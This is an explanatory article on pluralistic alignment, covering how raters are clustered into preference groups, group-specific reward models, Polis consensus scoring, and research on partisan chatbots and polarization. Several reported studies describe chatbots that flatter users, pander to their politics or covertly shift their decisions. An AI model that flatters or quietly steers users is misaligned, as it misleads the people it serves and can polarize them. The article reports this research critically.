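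These results don't show that real raters divide into groups, because the researchers created two groups and told the algorithm to look for two.

Sorting people also leaves each reward model with less data, which hurts small groups most. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the MaxMin experiments and found that the minority had to make up about 20% of raters before MaxMin served it roughly as well as the majority. Their own method uses everyone's choices to learn which traits of an answer matter, and each group's choices only to learn how much weight that group gives each trait. It won up to 20% more comparisons than MaxMin-RLHF. The method works because groups have much in common, which also weakens the case for entirely separate models.

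### Cutting a population that has no clusters

The groups that real raters belong to aren't known in advance, so developers often judge a clustering by how much of the variation between people it explains. This measure can be very misleading.

Suppose people's opinions follow a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Most people are near the middle, and there is no gap anywhere. K-means with two groups cuts the population at 0. The average person in the upper half scores √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the average person in the lower half scores −0.80. The variance between the groups is therefore 2/π, or 64% of the total. More cuts explain even more:

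| Number of groups | Variance explained | Typical distance from a person to their centroid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.34 |
| 8 | 97% | 0.19 |

When people form two real camps whose average ratings are four standard deviations apart, dividing them into those camps explains 80% of the variance in ratings. Cutting a single bell curve into three groups explains about as much, so an analyst who saw only the percentages could not distinguish the two cases.

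The cut at 0 also passes through the most crowded part of the population, as the quadrant borders do in Meta's five-country data, and 38% of people are within half a standard deviation of the cut.

### Better evidence that groups exist

One better test is whether the groups are separate. The silhouette score compares a, a person's average distance from the other members of their group, with b, their average distance from the members of the nearest other group:

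silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A silhouette score near 1 means a person is much closer to their own group than to any other, 0 means they are on the border between two groups, and a negative score means they would fit better in another group. Analysts often choose the number of groups that gives the highest average score across everyone.

A high average doesn't prove that there are separate groups either. In the bell curve cut at 0, someone on the border scores 0, someone one standard deviation away scores 0.70, and the average is about 0.55. The average falls when people differ along more independent dimensions, so no fixed threshold shows that groups exist. A fairer test is to run the same algorithm on artificial data with the same overall spread but no clusters, and see whether the real data score higher.

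Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, applied k-means to 348 people who had labeled English tweets as sexist or not, and to 390 who had labeled Spanish ones. They described each person by how often they said "sexist", how often they agreed with the majority, and the entropy of their labels. The entropy can be calculated from how often a person said "sexist", so it adds no information, but it does affect the distances between people. The best English solution had a silhouette score of 0.43, which would not easily pass as evidence of distinct groups. It divided people into three groups, whose members called an average of 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets sexist.

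For the Spanish raters, the silhouette score was better for two groups (0.465) than for three (0.349). But one of the two groups included people who called anywhere from 7% to 89% of tweets sexist. The researchers chose three groups, which separated strict raters from lenient ones and matched the English design. That was sensible for their purpose, though the data did not require it.

Each person labeled about 57 tweets, and different teams of six saw different tweets. If someone would find 42% of all tweets sexist, the share measured from 57 tweets would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points from chance alone, so some people near a border between groups are probably in the wrong one. In the English data, group membership was not significantly related to any demographic trait the researchers tested, including gender, age and country.

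A low silhouette score doesn't rule out groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. K-means recovered the groups only partly, with a silhouette score of 0.199. It measured distances mainly with a general numerical representation of the text of the preferred answers, in which differences of style may be small. Separate reward models for the computed groups still predicted 67.9% of choices correctly, compared with 46.9% for a single model.

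Another test is whether the groups are stable. An analyst can cluster two random samples from the same population, use each result to sort the same people, and check whether the same people are grouped together both times. If people vary equally along two independent dimensions, every line through the middle divides them equally well. Two samples may then produce borders at right angles, and the two ways of sorting will agree no more than chance. But the test doesn't detect that the split is arbitrary in the one-dimensional bell curve, because every large sample gives a cut close to 0. The test can therefore expose some arbitrary groups, but passing it doesn't prove that groups are real.

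The most informative test is how well the groups predict new people's answers. The analyst uses some of a new person's answers to place them in a group, then predicts their other answers from the group. A second model places the person on a continuous scale and predicts from their position. If people belong to tight camps, the exact position adds almost nothing to the prediction. In the bell curve, knowing only which half someone is in misses 36% of the variance that their exact position explains.

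### Value profiles

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested predictions for new people but did not compare them with those of a continuous model. They first had an encoder, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, write a short "value profile" from some of a person's ratings. The profile described values that might explain those ratings, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A decoder, a smaller model they had fine-tuned, then used the profile to predict the person's other ratings.

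To measure how useful a description is, they calculated how much it improves the decoder's predictions:

usable information = (error with no information about the rater) − (error with the description)

The decoder's error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the person's actual rating. The error was lowest when the decoder saw a person's past ratings directly. Value profiles kept more than 70% of the information in those ratings on the four largest datasets.

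The profiles were also more informative than a full list of demographic traits on four of the five datasets that included such traits. The exception was OpinionQA, where political affiliation was highly predictive. On the other four, demographics gave little or no benefit. The best predictions generally came from using both profiles and demographics.

The researchers then looked for a few profiles that could represent all the raters. They took 100 profiles at random and calculated how well each one predicted each rater's known ratings. For example, if the decoder used a profile and gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 to a rater's three choices, the profile's error for that rater would be −ln 0.9 − ln 0.7 − ln 0.3 = 1.67. Their algorithm searched for the two, four or eight profiles that gave the smallest total error when each rater was matched to the best-fitting one. This resembles hard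 EM, except that it selects group descriptions from a fixed list instead of refitting them. The researchers assigned each new rater to the profile that best predicted a sample of that rater's ratings.

According to the paper, two clusters kept 51% of the usable information on OpinionQA and 60% on DICES, a set of toxicity ratings. A chart in Taylor Sorensen's dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), covers all four large datasets and gives 56% for OpinionQA. The last row of the table shows the bell curve for comparison.

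| Dataset | 2 clusters | 4 clusters | 8 clusters | One profile per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (American opinions) | 56% | 69% | 77% | 74% |
| DICES (toxicity) | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| Hate speech | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgments) | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% |
| Bell curve without clusters (variance explained) | 64% | 88% | 97% | |

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that "perhaps most raters fall into one of very few 'modes' of agreement" on OpinionQA and DICES. The bell curve is another possible explanation. The DICES results are very close to what a smooth range of opinion would produce, although the rows are only roughly comparable because information and variance are different measures. The two DICES profiles, which described people with a high and a low tolerance for offensive language, could also easily be the two halves of one scale.

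On OpinionQA, one of the four clusters consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals. These clusters could appear whether Americans form separate camps on these questions or are spread along a line from left to right. The results therefore support the view that a few dimensions explain much of the disagreement, but not that people come in a few types. Comparing the clusters with a model that places each rater on one or two scales would help to show whether people form camps or a spectrum.

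Eight shared profiles did better than individual ones on DICES, though members of a cluster probably weren't identical. A language model wrote each individual profile after reading the person's ratings and could get the person wrong, whereas the clustering checked directly which shared profile fitted those ratings. DICES also has about 400 ratings per rater, compared with 43 in the hate speech data, which makes it much easier to assign people to the right cluster.

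Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may have missed real groups in the two datasets that did not cluster well. In one of these, ValuePrism, the researchers treated each of about 4,500 values, rights and duties as a separate rater. Eight profiles unsurprisingly could not cover them all, and because these raters are not people, the result is not evidence of how people divide.

### How many group models to build

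Groups can be useful even if they are arbitrary, just as shoe sizes are useful even though feet don't come in distinct types. The practical question is how many models serve people best, given the cost of building them and the data available for each.

*Beyond Majority Voting*, a 2026 paper, clusters annotators by how often they agree. It tries three and five groups and suggests that the number could depend on the available computing resources and data. That is a reasonable way to plan a project, but it means the number of groups at least partly reflects the budget.

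In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) ran the EM algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF on 200 simulated people. Each was based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions, and GPT-4o-mini estimated which chatbot responses that person would prefer. The population was not designed to contain groups. Dividing it into two groups gave a better estimate of its average preferences than pooling everyone, but using three or five groups gave a worse estimate than using two. The researchers suggest that each group had too little data or that EM had stopped at a poor solution.

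The sign estimator, which doesn't use groups, did best. It fits scores to agree with as many individual choices as possible, regardless of who made them. It disagreed with the population's true average preference on about 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the standard method. But the test measured only how well each method recovered an average. It doesn't show which method would best serve people far from the average, and serving them is the main reason for building group models.

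*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly, although with simulated robots and 30 scripted users. Each user wanted a different balance of qualities such as stability and speed, and labeled 50 or 100 short movements as good or bad. Two, three or five control policies (rules for choosing a robot's movements) generally served both the average user and the least satisfied 30% better than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. The individual policies did badly because each had so little data to learn from, and Kim and colleagues note that more individual methods could do better with plentiful data.

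They also argue that a company can check a handful of policies before release but not thousands. Regulators of powered exoskeletons, for example, require software validation and clinical evaluation. A chatbot developer who tests every model for safety can also check only a limited number.

Changing the number of models can also make some people worse off. If a developer replaces one model at the center of the bell curve with two at −0.80 and 0.80, the typical mismatch falls from 1 to 0.60. But the 31% of people between −0.40 and 0.40 were closer to the old model. Keeping that model as a third option would prevent this.

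Training can also make models more extreme than the groups they represent. Mohammadi and colleagues trained one model for each of their groups of English-language raters. After supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of the group's labels and shared examples, the models labeled 21.4%, 43.3% and 64.6% of test tweets sexist, close to the targets of 21.5%, 43.8% and 63.5%. The researchers then trained the models further, using DPO on tweets the groups disagreed about. After that, the most lenient group's model labeled only 1.5% of tweets sexist, and the strictest group's labeled 95.3% sexist. All three models gave the same label to only 6% of tweets.

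The raters had agreed far more often than that, but the training pairs contained only their disagreements. When the researchers added pairs from tweets on which the groups agreed, the models no longer exaggerated the disagreement. Someone who saw only the first DPO models would have concluded that the groups were much more polarized than they were.

### Reward models without groups

A developer can also represent disagreement without sorting anyone. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a small set of reward models that together reproduce how people divide on each pair of answers. If 30% of people prefer answer A to answer B, reward models with 30% of the total weight should score A higher. For reward models r_j with weights α_j, the set's predicted support for A is

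p̂ = Σ α_j × [1 if r_j scores A above B, otherwise 0]

The set is well calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p)² is small, where p is the true share of people who prefer A.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the size of the population. As in polling, if each reward model matched one randomly chosen person, the expected squared error with k models would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the typical error would be at most 10 percentage points. Their training method instead adds reward models one at a time, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones. In their experiments, the resulting sets were better calibrated than the best possible single reward model.

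The method doesn't use raters' identities or try to discover which groups they belong to. Pooled choices could not reveal the groups anyway. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair of answers then splits the population 50/50. The same happens if half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, although A is now nobody's first choice. To tell these populations apart, a researcher would have to know which choices came from the same person.

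A calibrated set of reward models can support all three kinds of pluralism once the developer has trained a language model on each one. The developer can show users several answers, let them choose the model they like, or select a model at random in proportion to its weight. Users who choose a model don't have to be assigned to a group first. But a reward model in the set may not match any real person's outlook, so it would be wrong to present it as representing a community's views.

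Computing groups from ratings requires several people to judge the same pair of responses, since one person's choice reveals little about how a population divides. Meta's Community Alignment dataset has several judgments per pair for some prompts, but many preference datasets have only one.

Halpern and colleagues also show that a developer can remove reward models whose scores conflict sharply with most people's preferences while losing only limited accuracy. They intend this to protect against extreme views. A reward model that reflects a small minority's harmless but unusual preferences could look the same by this measure, so someone would have to check what each model scores highly before removing it.

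## Chatbots for one political side

Political party is an obvious label for a group-specific chatbot, and it separated the trained models more clearly than the other four traits Zhao and colleagues tested. The usual objection to partisan chatbots is that they would polarize people, either by pushing their opinions apart or by making each side dislike the other more.

### CommunityLM

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) built an early pair of partisan models so that each side could learn what the other thinks. They started with about 1.07 million active American Twitter users and inferred each person's party from the politicians they followed. Anyone who followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republicans counted as a Democrat. They set the threshold for Republicans at only two to roughly match the parties' shares of Twitter users.

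These rules classified 182,788 users as Democrats and 72,186 as Republicans, leaving about three quarters of users in neither group. People who followed politicians from both parties, and who may well have mixed views, had no influence on either model.

The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on about 4.8 million tweets from each side. They tested the models against an April 2020 survey in which 3,080 Americans rated 30 public figures and groups, such as Joe Biden and labor unions, from 0 to 100. Each model completed a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier scored each completion as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1). If the Democratic model had the higher average score for a figure or group, the researchers predicted that Democrats had rated it higher.

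These predictions were right 97.3% of the time, averaged over five runs. Always answering "Democrats" would have been right 70% of the time. Averaging the sentiment of real tweets that mentioned the person or group was right 93.3% of the time, as was GPT-3 with its best prompt, which began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". The advantage over these two methods is about one item out of 30. The models' accuracy fell to 91.3% when the phrase ended in "is a" instead of "is the". About two thirds of the completions also appeared in the training tweets, so the models were often repeating what people had written.

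The models captured some disagreement within a party, but the test could not show this because it compared only which party was more favorable. For "Dr. Fauci is a", about the health official Anthony Fauci, the Republican model's three most likely next words were "liar" (3.0%), "joke" (2.7%) and "hero" (2.1%). Averaging the completions hides that disagreement by producing a single Republican view.

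### How much supporters of one side agree

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most people's political opinions are too loosely organized to count as an ideology. For example, someone may support absolute free speech and also want to ban certain children's books. *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* (Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, 2024) says later research suggests that the public has not become more consistent. This fits the Pew data on how many American liberals and conservatives hold a belief typical of the other side.

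People who vote alike do not necessarily share basic values. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen compared the Schwartz values of 20,464 voters with experts' ratings of the parties they had voted for. Voters' values shared 8% of their variance with the party's position on cultural issues (from green and liberal to traditional and nationalist), 4% with its position on economic policy, and 1% with its populism. With 8% shared variance, knowing a voter's values reduces the typical error in guessing their party's cultural position by only 4%.

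The links between values and voting were probably weak partly because people also vote for other reasons, such as a familiar candidate. The links were stronger among educated voters and in western Europe. A developer who trained a chatbot on a party's voters could not assume that those voters had similar values.

*Sharing the Same Political Ideology Yet Endorsing Different Values* (Hanel, Zarzeczna and Haddock, 2019) tested whether strong supporters of a political side agree with each other more than moderates do. It used European Social Survey data from 20 European countries and Israel to compare 2,264 people who placed themselves at the far left of an 11-point political scale, 2,262 at the far right and 18,705 near the center.

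People on the far left differed from one another more than people in the center did on all ten of Schwartz's values. Their variance was from 5% higher (universalism) to 36% higher (power). People on the far right also differed more than those in the center on every value except conformity. Even on attitudes toward immigrants, the variance was 74% higher on the far left than in the center, and 14% higher on the far right.

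"Left" and "right" mean different things in different countries, which explains some of this variety. But when Hanel and colleagues looked at each country separately, the far left was still more varied than the center in 77% of comparisons, and the far right in 74%. Another possible explanation is that people who choose the end of a political scale also tend to choose the ends of other scales.

Hanel and colleagues cite a study by Ondish and Stern (2017) in which American liberals and conservatives each agreed among themselves on issues such as welfare and gun control more than moderates did. A partisan model may therefore represent its side better on American policy questions than on Europeans' basic values.

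### Chatbots that agree with their users

A partisan chatbot will often tell its users that they are right. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested how this affects the way people look for information. In a study that took each participant about 20 minutes, 223 people used a search chatbot based on GPT-4 to research universal health care, student debt or funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities, and then wrote a short essay. Some chatbots favored the participant's existing opinion, some opposed it, and some were neutral.

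| Measure | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions favoring the person's view, minus share against it | 42.9 points | 15.6 points | 12.3 points |
| The same difference for sentences in the essay | 51.7 points | 34.8 points | 15.6 points |
| Shift toward a stronger form of the original opinion, on a six-point scale | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The agreeing chatbot clearly made people's questions more one-sided. The evidence that it changed their opinions is weaker, because the difference from the neutral chatbot narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The neutral group also came from an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned between it and the other two groups. Participants rated the agreeing chatbot as hardly more biased than the neutral one, but noticed when a chatbot was biased against them.

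Some of the one-sidedness came from using any chatbot, even a neutral one. In the earlier experiment, the difference between favorable and unfavorable questions was 15 to 16 points with neutral chatbots and 1.5 points with an ordinary search engine.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports clearer effects on opinions in three experiments with 3,285 Americans. The first experiment covered gun control, and the second covered abortion, immigration and universal health care, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). Some participants talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and others to one instructed to challenge them. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

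*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with a control group, a chatbot that validated people's views made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher. A chatbot that challenged people's views made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

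The third experiment separated the effects of flattery and information. One-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A partisan chatbot could therefore polarize people without flattering them, just by choosing which facts to mention.

#### When the chatbot takes the other side

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them that it might be biased. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

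Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the chatbot's side. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. After talking to the liberal version, Republicans gave education 5.0 points more and cut public safety by 6.6 points.

This suggests that the effect on polarization depends on who uses which chatbot. If everyone used the same chatbot, even a biased one would move both parties in the same direction. Two partisan chatbots would push the parties apart if each party used its own.

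The evidence for that last effect is mixed. In a second task, participants learned about obscure political topics. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the chatbot on their own political side made both Democrats and Republicans less favorable to ideas backed by the other side. But it didn't significantly increase their support for ideas their party already tended to favor, possibly because support was already high or because the neutral chatbot had raised it too.

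In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, only 54% of the participants who talked to a biased chatbot recognized the bias, and those who did seemed to be influenced about as much as the rest. By contrast, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a study of 2,144 people, reports that a chatbot was less effective at correcting misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. An openly partisan chatbot may therefore influence people who oppose its politics less than Fisher and colleagues' chatbots, whose bias was hidden.

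#### Evidence that agreeable chatbots can bring people closer

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that agreeable chatbots polarize people. The researchers gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, while others decided without one.

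The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who tried to predict the result, 82% expected these people to move further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learned from the chatbot's advice and took into account its tendency to agree. The gap narrowed more when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments and stated more facts. When the researchers told the chatbot to be even more agreeable, the gap narrowed less, but it was no wider than in the group without a chatbot.

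These results conflict less with those of Rathje and colleagues than they first appear to. Neither study found that an ordinary chatbot polarized people, and in both, telling the chatbot to agree more with people shifted the results toward polarization. The topics also differed. Many of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study had a correct answer that the chatbot could help people find, while people's views on abortion or gun control are often part of their political identity. A chatbot that presents only one party's case would leave out the opposing arguments that seemed to bring people together.

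Ordinary chatbots may also adapt to a user's politics. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to play users with different political views, who talked to ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's chatbot, about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots moved toward the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users. The study included no human participants, so it does not show how this affects people's opinions.

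### Distorted pictures of the other side

A partisan model can also mislead people about their opponents. If a Democrat asks a Republican chatbot what Republicans think, an exaggerated answer could confirm a stereotype. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 500 American partisans about buying environmentally friendly products and had them guess how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats thought the average Republican opposed such products, but the average Republican moderately supported them. Democrats' guesses were off by 1.49 standard deviations, compared with 0.24 for Republicans' guesses about Democrats.

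The researchers then told GPT-4o to answer as a typical Republican or a typical Democrat. On a five-point scale, the real Republicans averaged 3.73 and the real Democrats 4.15. The Republican chatbot scored 3.08 and the Democratic one 4.58, so the gap between the chatbots was about three and a half times the gap between the people.

Even so, a ten-minute conversation with the other side's chatbot made people's guesses more accurate, by 0.39 points on average. Democrats improved more, as their guesses about Republicans had been even less accurate than the Republican chatbot. Republicans improved slightly, although their guesses about Democrats had already been more accurate than the Democratic chatbot. The researchers measured the chatbots' positions with multiple-choice questions, and the chatbots may have sounded more moderate in conversation.

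People also felt 4.3 points warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Since everyone in this study talked to a chatbot from the other party, the researchers ran another experiment with control groups. Democrats who talked to a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29, compared with 17 for those who discussed cats and dogs or played Space Invaders.

In a further experiment, 1,069 people chose between talking to a real opponent and thinking about their own death, each for three minutes. Among those who had first spent five minutes with a chatbot from the other party, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the control group.

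These experiments show that an exaggerated chatbot can still be more accurate than what people already believe. They don't show that exaggeration is harmless, because the researchers did not compare the chatbots with more accurate ones. Someone who already understands the other side could learn something false from an exaggerated chatbot, and one that matched the survey answers might have corrected Democrats' beliefs further.

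#### A chatbot that disagrees with its own party

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) varied a chatbot's party and opinion separately. Its 1,983 American participants discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Each conversation had at most four exchanges.

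The researchers measured polarization as how much more warmly people felt toward their own party than toward the other, a gap that averaged 47.5 points beforehand. Compared with a chatbot from the person's own party that agreed with them, one from the other party that agreed reduced the gap by 5.3 points, mainly by making people warmer toward the other party. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly by making people cooler toward their own party. People's positions on the issue did not change, and they found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying.

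Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot that shares a user's party and agrees with them increases polarization compared with no conversation. But it suggests that partisan chatbots don't always reinforce party loyalty. A chatbot that took the most common liberal position would sometimes disagree with a liberal who supports more military spending. A chatbot that described the disagreements within its party might have a similar effect on many more users.

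### People choosing different chatbots

Chatbots can also become partisan without anyone designing them for a party. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which Democrats and Republicans choose different chatbots, developers train each chatbot on its own users' feedback, and the growing differences attract audiences that are even more partisan.

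In one experiment, 1,884 Americans compared answers from four AI systems, then chose one to help them and were paid for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The parties' choices differed by 10 percentage points in the first task and by 20 in a later, paid one. In 71% of cases, people returned to a model they had preferred before.

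Conservatives may have a reason to look for an alternative to shared chatbots. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) found in nearly 150,000 simulated conversations that language models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. A separate conservative chatbot is one possible response, but correcting this difference in the shared ones would treat people more equally without splitting them up.

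#### Training on one party's feedback

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether partisan feedback makes models diverge. They used DPO to train two copies of each of three open models on 500 OpinionQA questions on which the parties differed most. One copy learned from simulated raters, 90% of them Democrats, and the other from simulated raters, 90% of them Republicans. On 160 new questions with large party differences, the two copies gave different answers 41% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. Some of this divergence may be random variation between training runs, but the average difference was in the expected political direction in all 15 runs.

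The simulated raters were much more partisan than real people because each one always preferred the available answer that was most popular in their party. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support a policy. If one group of real raters were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and a second group were the reverse, 54% of the first group and 46% of the second would support it. With simulated raters, those figures would be 90% and 10%, so the gap would grow from 8 points to 80.

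Sharing feedback reduced the divergence. In a smaller test, the researchers gradually replaced each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population.

| Feedback from the whole population | New questions on which the two models differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The researchers ran each condition only once, with one very small model, so the exact figures are uncertain. Competing companies would also have to agree to share feedback, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each group's preferences.

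#### When small differences grow

The researchers also simulated 5,000 users choosing among four models that learned from their audiences. Small differences between the models could grow, but only under some conditions. A simplified version with two chatbots shows why. Suppose they start at −x and +x on a scale from left to right, and their audiences average −kx and +kx. The number k is larger when people pay more attention to politics in choosing a chatbot. In each round, training moves a chatbot a fraction η of the way toward its audience and a fraction λ of the way back toward the center. Its new distance from the center is

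x × [1 + η(k − 1) − λ]

The chatbots move apart only if η(k − 1) is greater than λ. If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.05, the distance between them grows by 5% per round when k is 2, but shrinks by 3% when k is 1.2. If both chatbots learn from all users equally, both audiences average 0, so the distance always shrinks.

Törnberg and colleagues found that the choices people made in the earlier experiment could come from strong reactions to small political differences or weak reactions to large ones. They also have not tested whether users would notice the differences that the researchers' training produced and switch chatbots because of them.

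A single shared chatbot could still give the two sides different answers. When the researchers trained Mistral-7B on balanced feedback labeled with each rater's party, it gave self-identified Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of new questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained the same way, did so for only 3–4%.

### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured opinions right after a single session. Lira Luttges and colleagues contacted Democrats again a week after their conversation with a Republican chatbot and found that most of the added warmth was gone. In the experiment by Kim, Seckin and colleagues, almost all the effects were gone at least four weeks later. The exception was that people who had talked to a disagreeing member of their own party still saw a larger distance between their own position and their party's.

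The changes that agreeable chatbots cause may fade in the same way, but people who use a partisan chatbot every day would keep hearing its arguments. No published study appears to have followed people who regularly use a chatbot adapted to their political group. The closest evidence is about personal relationships. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies, one of which followed Americans for three weeks and found that sycophantic AI changed how they approached the people closest to them. A comparable political study would randomly assign people to a partisan or a shared chatbot for several months, then compare their opinions and their beliefs and feelings about the other party.

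## Opinion groups in Polis and Anthropic's public constitution

Clusters can also help people agree on rules for one shared model. Polis, an online consultation tool, divides participants into opinion groups and then ranks statements by how much support they have in every group. In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which experiments with public input into AI, used Polis to write principles for a chatbot.

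### How Polis forms groups

An organizer starts a Polis "conversation" with a question and some seed statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software turns votes into groups:

1. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement, but they can add their own for others to vote on.
2. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. The software fills each blank with the statement's average and drops anyone who cast fewer than seven votes.
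3. Principal components analysis finds the two directions along which people's votes differ most, which become the axes of a map. People with many blanks would bunch in the middle, so the software multiplies each person's distance from the center by √(number of statements / number the person voted on). Someone who voted on a quarter of the statements moves twice as far out.
4. K-means groups people by their positions on the map. The software tries two to five groups and picks the number with the best silhouette score, but changes the number only after it has come out best four times in a row.

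The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, confirms in its documentation that Polis uses k-means and silhouette scores. The project's *Opinion Groups* adds that there is no one "right way" to detect groups. Polis can't report that a population isn't divided into groups, because the lowest number of groups it tries is two.

In 2015, Taiwanese organizers used Polis to consult people about regulating Uber. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and 1,238 remained after moderation and the seven-vote rule. They formed one group in favor of Uber and one against it. The map's two axes captured 22% and 6% of the variation in votes, so the grouping left out the other 72%. Both groups supported some measures, such as requiring liability insurance for drivers.

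### Group-informed consensus

Polis finds such statements with a score that the documentation page *Group Informed Consensus* explains. For each group g, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with statement s, then multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

P(agree | g, s) = (1 + agree votes in g) / (2 + all votes in g)

score(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

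The added 1 and 2 keep a few early votes from producing an extreme estimate. If a group has cast three votes and all of them agree, its estimate is 0.8. Passes count as votes, so they lower the score as much as disagreement does.

Suppose 100 people vote on statements A and B. The table shows two ways of dividing them into groups without changing anyone's vote. Its figures leave out the added 1 and 2.

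| Groups | Statement | Support in first group | Support in second group | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 people | A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| 80 and 20 people | B | 60% | 65% | 61% | 0.39 |
| 50 and 50 people | A | 80% | 72% | 76% | 0.58 |
| 50 and 50 people | B | 90% | 32% | 61% | 0.29 |

A majority vote would favor A under either division. With groups of 80 and 20, the score favors B, because most of the smaller group does not support A. The second division separates a group that mostly likes B from one that mostly doesn't, so the score favors A. Polis could produce the second division if the conversation contained more statements on issues related to B, since the groups depend on all the votes together.

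The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five.

According to the documentation, the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. Another page, *Opinion Group*, notes that an organizer could define the groups by people's answers to hand-picked statements. That would give whoever picked the statements considerable influence over what counts as consensus.

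Some newer methods rely less on one set of groups. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that used two methods to find statements with broad support. One ranked statements by their support in the demographic group that supported them least. The other came from Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on X. It places people on a continuous scale instead of in groups, and favors statements whose support does not depend on people's positions on that scale. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes a method with guarantees for all subsets of voters, not only for groups chosen beforehand.

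### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model compares possible answers against the principles, and these comparisons replace some of the human judgments used in ordinary training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when members of the public supplied the principles.

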